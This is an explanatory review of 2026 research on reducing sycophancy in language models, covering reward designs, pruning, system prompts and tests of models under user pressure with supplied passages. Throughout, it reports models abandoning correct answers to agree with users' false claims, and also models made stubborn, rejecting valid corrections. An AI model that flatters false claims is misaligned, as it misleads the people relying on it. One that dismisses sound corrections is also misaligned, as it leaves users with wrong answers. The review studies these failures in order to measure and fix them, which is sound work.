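Synthetic data and pinpoint tuning both need correct answers for training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses reinforcement learning without correct answers. Its reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 to encourage honest answers in surveys.

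For each true-or-false question, the model writes 64 responses to a prompt in which the user pushes an opinion. Each response has an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". A response earns a reward for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

answer reward = log(actual share of the answer / predicted share of the answer)

where the predicted share is a geometric average over the group. Suppose the user says that a false statement is true, and 60% of the responses answer "false" even though every response predicted 45%. Each "false" answer then earns log(0.60/0.45), or 0.29, while each "true" answer earns log(0.40/0.55), or −0.32. A second part of the reward depends on how accurate the response's prediction was.

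The idea is that answers that follow the user won't be surprisingly common if the responses predict how often the group will give them. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and in a large enough group, following the user receives a lower average reward than answering honestly. They don't prove that training with this reward will make a model less sycophantic. Answering honestly here means reporting what the model believes, so the method can't correct a mistaken belief.

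They tested the method on SmolLM3 3B with 800 training questions and 100 test questions. Their flip rate is the share of all questions on which adding the user's statement changes the answer, whether or not the original answer was right. It fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the statement rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 points.

The table compares this method with methods that use correct answers. SMART, published by other researchers in 2025, searches for reasoning that does not give in to the user, then trains the model on it. The "correctness reward" gives a point for the right answer instead of using the Bayesian Truth Serum. The plain prompt asks only for an answer, while the other prompt also asks for a prediction.

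| Training of SmolLM3 3B | Plain prompt: flip rate | Plain prompt: accuracy under pressure | Prediction prompt: flip rate | Prediction prompt: accuracy under pressure | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 4% | +13 points | 7% | +20 points | 9.37 |
| Synthetic data | 1% | +22 points | 2% | +22 points | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | +19 points | 19% | −12 points | 0.11 |
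| SMART | 17% | 0 points | 16% | +14 points | 1.10, without the search |
| Correctness reward | 5% | +17 points | 2% | +22 points | 6.85 |

On the plain prompt, the Bayesian Truth Serum did about as well as synthetic data and pinpoint tuning, since a 3-point gap is about three questions. But it used more than 80 times as much compute, mostly because it generates 64 responses per question. On this evidence, the 2023 method is better for factual questions with known answers. The label-free reward could be useful where correct answers are expensive to obtain, but the experiment didn't include such questions.

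It also worked less reliably on other models. With the plain prompt, the flip rates of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B rose by 0.7 to 3 points after training, though Qwen3 started at only 10% and had less room to improve. Phi-3's rate fell by 9 points, but the researchers had to choose its checkpoint by hand, using the correct answers. The automatic rule had selected a version that answered the same way with and without the user's statement. Such a model never flips, so a low flip rate is meaningless unless accuracy is also high.

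It isn't clear why the method works when it does. A reward based only on the accuracy of the predictions, which doesn't depend on the model's answer, still cut SmolLM3's flip rate by about 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have discouraged agreement by telling the model it would be rewarded for surprisingly common answers. They trained each version only once, so chance could also explain some of the differences.

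### New wordings and longer arguments

A model that contradicts one kind of user statement may still accept another. Wei and colleagues built their synthetic data from a single template, in which users gave their name and credentials and then said whether they agreed with a claim. The test with sums changed the subject but kept almost the same introduction and the same two answer options. It is therefore good evidence of transfer to a new subject, but not to new wording.

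On SmolLM3, the model trained on synthetic data also resisted the user's false claims when the prompt asked for a prediction. Pinpoint tuning didn't transfer in the same way, and its accuracy under that prompt fell by 15 points even when the user made no claim. This comparison used LoRA on the selected heads, so the original pinpoint tuning method might do better.

Training models to resist objections also did little to stop them from echoing users' opinions. Chen and colleagues tested their trained Llama 2 13B models on the same kinds of survey question used with PaLM. The original model matched the user's view 83.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% after full SFT and 81.3% after pinpoint tuning. The training had taught the models to stand by factual answers when a user objected, which is different from giving a first opinion.

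Training sets should vary how users express their claims and include the wordings that most persuade models. Du and colleagues found that commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, while hesitant claims and reports of someone else's belief were among the least. These results partly match those of the claim-framing study, in which attributing a claim to an expert had a large effect and hesitant wording had the smallest. None of the training methods here has been tested on such a range of wordings.

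Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An assistant that remembers past conversations may therefore be more sycophantic than it appears in tests with anonymous users.

Mytsyk and colleagues trained separate versions of their models on five-turn conversations in which the user keeps arguing. The average number of turns before the model first gave in rose by 0.2 to 1.0 in all five models, but the increase was statistically significant in only three.

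These gains are hard to interpret because a model could score well on two of the three kinds of conversation by never changing its answer. Such a model would last an average of 2.5 turns on the third kind, which used questions with false premises. Phi-3, which improved most overall, lasted 2.96. The models were also trained on conversations of the same length and type, so the gains don't show that training on single questions prepares a model for a long argument. The researchers didn't test synthetic data or pinpoint tuning on these conversations.

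### When the user is right

Training a model to contradict false user claims can also teach it to reject valid corrections. For example, if the model misreads a passage and answers that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1935, it may reject a user's correction of the date. The design of the training examples affects how likely this is.

The filter keeps only statements that the model could already judge, so the synthetic data include users who are right but none who know something the model doesn't. The model is therefore never trained on an example where listening to the user would help. Mytsyk and colleagues count a change from a wrong answer to a right one as a flip, so a model improves its score by ignoring good corrections as well as bad ones.

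Chen and colleagues' training conversations are better in this respect because they include wrong first answers that the model then corrects. After pinpoint tuning, Llama 2 13B was right on 47.0% of questions before the user objected and 47.6% after. It kept about 87% of its correct answers, so it must have corrected roughly as many wrong answers as it abandoned right ones. If these averages cover the same questions, it corrected about one in eight of its mistakes.

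But the user in these conversations always makes the same objection and never gives a reason or another answer. The model can only check its own work, so the results don't show whether it would accept a good argument. To teach it to do so, a developer could add conversations in which the user points to the sentence in the passage that the model misread, and pair them with others in which the user misquotes the passage. The right response would then depend on the passage, so the model couldn't lower its loss by always changing its answer or always keeping it.

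## Whether reliance on supplied text reduces or increases agreement with users

A retrieved passage and a user's claim both reach the model as text in the prompt, often in the same message. Training a model to answer from passages could therefore either reduce or increase sycophancy. A model that learns to rely on passages in particular should get better at contradicting users who misstate them, but one that learns to rely on whatever the prompt asserts should become easier for users to mislead.

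### What each outcome would look like

Suppose a supplied passage gives 1932 as the year the Harlow Bridge opened, but the user says 1928. A model that relies on passages would answer 1932, while one that relies on the whole prompt would often accept 1928. But the answer 1932 doesn't prove that the model is following the passage. It may just have become less likely to change its answers, and it takes several tests to tell which explanation is right.

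| Situation | Relies on the whole prompt | Relies on passages | Rarely changes its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has read the passage and answered 1932. The user says 1928. | Often 1928 | 1932 | 1932 |
| The model has misread the passage and answered 1957. The user quotes the line with 1932. | 1932 | 1932 | 1957 |
| There is no passage. The user gives a wrong date for a famous bridge. | Often the user's date | The right date | The right date |

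Ordinary training data for grounded answering can't favour one of these models over another, because the users in it rarely claim anything about the answer. Training only on answers likewise can't favour one model over another on refusals.

Training on counterfactual passages is a further risk because it teaches the model to override its memory, which is its main protection against a false claim when no passage covers the question. The model could therefore become more sycophantic when it has no passage, even as it becomes more faithful to the passages it is given.

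### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deferring to a user's false claim is one case of a broader, mostly useful process in which a model revises its answer because of information in the prompt. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic test. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that Llama 3.3 70B rated most plausible, to make the error tempting.

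The researchers then varied the source of the claim, which could be the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model itself called. Every kind of source made models give up some correct answers, credible sources far more often than the user, and the user somewhat more often than a third party with no credentials. Models also adopted the claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

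In another test, the user supported one wrong option and an outside source supported another. When the models gave up their correct answer, they chose the more trustworthy source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is encouraging for grounded answering because it suggests that these models already give a textbook more weight than a user's opinion.

However, apart from the tool results, each "source" was only one sentence in the prompt, such as "A standard textbook for this subject gives the answer as..." Most models shifted their answers nearly as much when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer as when the tool really returned it. A user who is wrong about the Harlow Bridge could therefore be more persuasive by adding that a reference book gives 1928.

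Training on passages might make a model even more likely to accept false claims that users attribute to a source, if it learns to rely on anything that sounds like one. A developer could guard against this with examples in which the user attributes a false claim to a book the model can't see, while the supplied passage contradicts it. The target answer would follow the passage and mention the disagreement.

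### Whether it matters who sees the answer

Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. A common explanation for sycophancy is that models seek the user's approval, but in that case the claim should have had less effect when only the grader would see the answer.

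Models that ignored the message about their audience would produce the same result, so the researchers asked the models who would receive the reply. They also added a side task in which the best choice depended on the audience: one option earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while the other always earned 0.4. The researchers report that the models understood who would receive the reply and used that information where it mattered.

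The result is good evidence that models don't adjust their factual answers to suit a particular reader, but weaker evidence against approval as the original cause. Models in both conditions were told that only factual correctness would count, which may have discouraged any attempt to please. Preference training could also leave a model with a habit of agreeing regardless of who is reading.

### When low sycophancy is stubbornness

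Shapira and colleagues tested whether models that resist users also resist useful corrections. They added questions that the models had answered wrongly, and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. With these added, half of the suggestions were correct and half were false. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggestions.

| Model | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a credible source |
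|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These figures count correct suggestions as well as false ones, so they aren't sycophancy rates. A model that accepted every correct suggestion and rejected every false one would score 50% in both columns. Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from credible sources. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false suggestions from those sources and at least 56% of the false ones from users.

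Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available at the time, since the model can't look up the right answer. By that standard, a model can reasonably accept a false claim from a credible source such as a textbook, but Sonnet 5 too readily follows users who offer no support. Opus 5 has the opposite problem, unless it had good reason to be more confident in its first answers. The researchers acknowledge that differences in confidence could explain part of the contrast between models.

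They therefore also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model. They used two system prompts that warned only about users, one of which told the model not to change its answer just because the user pushed back. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. When these measures made a model less likely to follow users, they also made it less likely to follow credible sources. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

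One of the prompts told the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim was correct. On questions from two science and common-sense tests, it reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave in to the user from 57.4% to 21.8%. But with the same prompt, the model's accuracy on ordinary trivia questions, which included no user claim, fell from 62.4% to 37.2%.

None of this work involved fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that training against sycophancy must make a model stubborn. But it strengthens the case for reporting correction rates alongside flip rates.

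### Removing weights that support sycophancy

Deference to supplied text and deference to users could rise and fall together without depending on the same parts of the model. To test for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues looked for individual weights that supported sycophantic answers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, set 1,000 of them to zero in each model, and measured what else changed.

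They scored each weight w by the average of

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

over 512 sycophantic answers, where ℓ is the loss on the answer. This estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. For example, a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −5 scores 0.1, so removing it should make the sycophantic answer slightly less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then removed the highest-scoring ones from the rest. Their selection examples included no claims from outside sources.

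Removing about one weight in ten million substantially reduced how often the models gave up correct answers under user influence. On new questions with the same wordings, the share of correct answers given up fell from 57.4% to 37.5% for Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% for Qwen. When a user objected after the model had answered, Llama's share fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. No score on the 12 general tests fell by more than 4 points in either model.

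The models also became less responsive to credible sources. The table gives the average shift towards the suggested answer in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. A shift of 5.59 would raise a probability of 1% to 73%, and a shift of 3.63 would raise it from 1% to 28%.

| Suggestion | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
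| False, from a credible source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Correct, from a credible source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of useful corrections by 53% and that of false user claims by 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%, respectively. Pruning therefore made both models less responsive to useful corrections, but the trade-off was smaller in Qwen, which suggests that a better method could reduce it.

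The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, and 39% of the 1,000 selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while selecting weights for plain factual recall gave about 1%. The two behaviours share some weights, but most of the selected weights differed, so training might change one behaviour more than the other.

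### Real evidence under user pressure

One-sentence sources are a poor substitute for the long passages in a RAG system. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) used text from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report in which experts rate their confidence in each finding. For each of 770 findings, 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters had to choose the experts' rating (very high, high, medium or low). A user then argued for a rating far from the correct one.

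The researchers first supplied the finding alone, then added a summary of the evidence, the remaining research gaps, and finally the experts' explanation of their confidence. The table shows accuracy when the user said that several researchers considered the evidence weaker or stronger than it was.

| Model | Finding only | With evidence | With research gaps | With experts' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
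| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Without pressure or supporting text, Mistral had scored 52.9% and Qwen 50.5%, so the user's claim eliminated almost all of their correct answers. The evidence summary restored some of them, but it lowered the scores of Llama and Gemma. In the last column, the text included the experts' rating, which is in effect the answer. The models still failed to give that rating in 41–53% of cases, and Koneru and colleagues report that some shifts towards the user persisted.

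Some of these errors may not be sycophancy. The user's messages ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model could have read them as an instruction to give the rating the user favored. The text on research gaps also partly supports a user who says the evidence is weak. Without the experts' explanation of how they weighed those gaps, a model may reasonably read the passage as supporting a lower rating.

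The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, probably kept a stable score under this kind of pressure because it chose "high" almost every time, rather than because it resisted the pressure. It scored 54.2% on the bare findings both with and without the pressure, and "high" was the right rating for 53.9% of them. The 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions scored 0% under the same pressure.

These results look worse than those of Shapira and colleagues, whose models usually followed a credible source over the user. The models here were older and much smaller, and they had to judge the strength of evidence instead of following a source that named the answer. The user also claimed support from other researchers, so the conflict was less one-sided than one between a passage and an unsupported opinion. The experiments don't show how a current frontier model would do on this task, or whether training on grounded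 answers would help.

### Measuring evidence and pressure separately

When a user pushes for a conclusion and also supplies a relevant fact, either could have caused the model to change its answer. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate the two by testing each scenario with and without new evidence, and with and without pressure. In a medical scenario, the question is whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The evidence is a culture that grows harmful bacteria, and the pressure comes from a clinic director who wants a prescription before a holiday closure.

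The effect of evidence, E, is the average change from adding evidence in the two pressure conditions. The effect of pressure, P, is calculated the same way. Suppose a model gives antibiotics a probability of 40% with neither, 80% with the evidence, 50% with the pressure, and 85% with both. Then

E = [(80 − 40) + (85 − 50)]/2 = 37.5 points

P = [(50 − 40) + (85 − 80)]/2 = 7.5 points

The researchers ran 36 such scenarios on two small models. Besides probabilities, they asked the models for a verdict (oppose, uncertain or support) and a recommended action on a five-step scale. They measured the effect on these two answers as the share of comparisons in which the addition moved the answer towards the favoured conclusion, minus the share in which it moved the answer away.

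| Model and type of answer | Evidence | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, verdict | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B, recommended action | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recommended action | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Evidence affected Qwen's verdicts more than pressure did, but its recommended actions followed the pressure, and evidence had no clear effect on them. A test that measures only a model's verdicts about what is true could therefore miss sycophancy in its advice.

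A small P can also mislead, because opposite changes cancel out. If pressure raises a probability by 10 points in one scenario and lowers it by 10 in another, P is zero although both answers moved. Guo and Cui therefore also report the average movement regardless of direction. When they told Gemma 3 12B not to let a stakeholder's wishes change its judgment, its P for probabilities fell by 9.0 points but its average movement rose by 6.7. The model had started to move away from what the stakeholder wanted, which is no more based on the evidence than giving in.

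Gemma did better with a combined instruction to revise its judgment when new evidence was relevant and to resist pressure that added no facts. When pressure was present, this instruction increased the effect of evidence on Gemma's probabilities by 23.5 points. The estimates for Qwen and Llama were also positive, but too uncertain to establish an improvement. The instruction tests used only 12 scenarios, so the Gemma result mainly suggests that a model can use evidence better without becoming more deferential.

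In these scenarios, evidence and pressure always favour the same conclusion, so the results don't show which would have more influence if they conflicted. The pressure also comes from someone described in the case file, not from the user. But the same design would suit the Harlow Bridge example. An evaluator could add or remove the passage and the user's claim independently, include cases where they disagree, and run the test before and after fine-tuning.

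### Sycophancy after training on grounded answers

In the main tests of CINGS, *Finetune-RAG*, Trust-Align and RBA, no user disputes the passage, so their gains in grounding don't settle whether relying on supplied text makes models agree with users more or less. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this. Before using reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned models on passage-based answers with no pressure in the prompts and measured sycophancy after this stage.

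The dataset has 800 groups of examples about mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion, each with a question and two passages that support opposite answers. The training answers take a clear position in two or three sentences and use the passage as the main evidence. In the tests, a user argues for one of the positions, regardless of which passage the model was given, and may claim to be a student, a specialist or a Nobel laureate.

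The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B kept to the position it should take from the same passage without pressure. An automatic judge counted a reply as consistent unless it clearly contradicted that position.

| Stage | Factual: user agrees with passage | Factual: user contradicts passage | Opinion: user agrees with passage | Opinion: user contradicts passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.9% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 89.7% |
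| After SFT on grounded answers | 88.1% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 77.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98.4% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 95.8% |

SFT made the model less consistent under pressure in every column. Another measure is how much answers change between low and high pressure, where lower is better. According to the paper's text, SFT slightly improved this score, but in the paper's tables the score rose from 0.030 to 0.143 for Llama and from 0.014 to 0.119 for DeepSeek-R1 8B.

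It is unclear whether this result supports the worry that grounded training makes models more sycophantic. Consistency on factual questions fell by about 10 points even when the user agreed with the passage. Greater deference to the user can't explain that drop, because following the user and following the passage would have led to the same answer. When the user contradicted the passage, the drop was only about 2 points larger.

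Pressure still seems to have affected consistency. On factual questions, the gap in consistency between the mildest and strongest pressure grew from 2.8 points before SFT to 9.4 after it. Training on prompts without user claims may have made such claims unfamiliar and the answers erratic, or the short, decisive answers may have made contradictions easier for the judge to detect. Counting how many of the inconsistent replies moved towards the user would help distinguish these explanations from sycophancy.

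### Rewarding grounding and resistance together

In the second stage, Mohsin and colleagues used reinforcement learning with prompts that included both a passage and a user's claim. The model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned to favour those with above-average rewards. The reward had separate terms for different parts of the desired behaviour:

R = a · R_resist + b · R_context + c · R_position − d · R_agree

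The resistance term is high if the reply doesn't contradict the answer given without pressure, and the context term is high if the reply agrees with that answer. The position term applies only when the user contradicts the passage, and it rewards clearly siding with the passage. The last term penalizes hedging or agreeing with the user. For mathematics and physics, the researchers add a correctness term with the same formula as the context term.

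Suppose the user says the Harlow Bridge opened in 1928. The table gives idealized rewards for two versions of the passage, with all four weights set to 1 and the extra correctness term left out.

| Date in the passage | Model's reply | Resistance | Context | Position | Agreement penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1932 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1932 | 1928 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
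| 1928 | 1928 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1928 | 1932 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reply that follows the passage has the higher reward in both cases, so the model can't do well by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the user. This is the main advantage over synthetic data in which the right answer depends on what the model already knows. However, the penalty also applies when the user is right. If its weight were large enough, the model would learn to contradict users who agree with the passage.

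After this stage, Llama 3.1 was more consistent than before any training in all four columns of the earlier table, including those where the user contradicted the passage. Averaged over seven models, consistency rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. The gains are small because the original models were already highly consistent under this kind of pressure.

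The training had a larger effect on a test without passages, in which the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Across five models, sycophancy rates fell from 69–80% to 53–64%. Learning to follow passages over users therefore doesn't seem to have made these models more deferential when no passage was present, though they still went along with the wrong answer more than half the time.

Other parts of the evidence are less reliable. The paper's tables conflict on whether the trained Llama 3.1 was more consistent than the original on factual questions. They also list identical scores for that model on factual and opinion questions for all four main measures, which is probably a mistake. The paper defines its measure of faithfulness to the passage in two incompatible ways. In one, a high score is good, and in the other, it means the model gives the same answer regardless of the passage. The reported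 gains on that measure therefore can't show that the model used passages better.

The method also trains models to follow wrong passages. When two passages support opposite answers to a mathematics question, at least one is wrong, but training rewards the model for agreeing with whichever one it is given. A general assistant would also need training examples in which the passage is outdated and the user supplies better evidence.

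Mohsin and colleagues distinguish pressure from evidence in principle. A user who says "As a doctor, I expect you to agree" applies pressure, while one who explains how the body processes a drug provides evidence. But the users in their training prompts only assert opinions and credentials, so the model has no chance to learn that a user can be a useful source. If the original passage gives 1932 as the Harlow Bridge's opening year and a user pastes a newer record showing 1933, a well-trained model should report the conflict and explain why the newer record might be more reliable, but a model trained only to side with the original passage might keep answering 1932.
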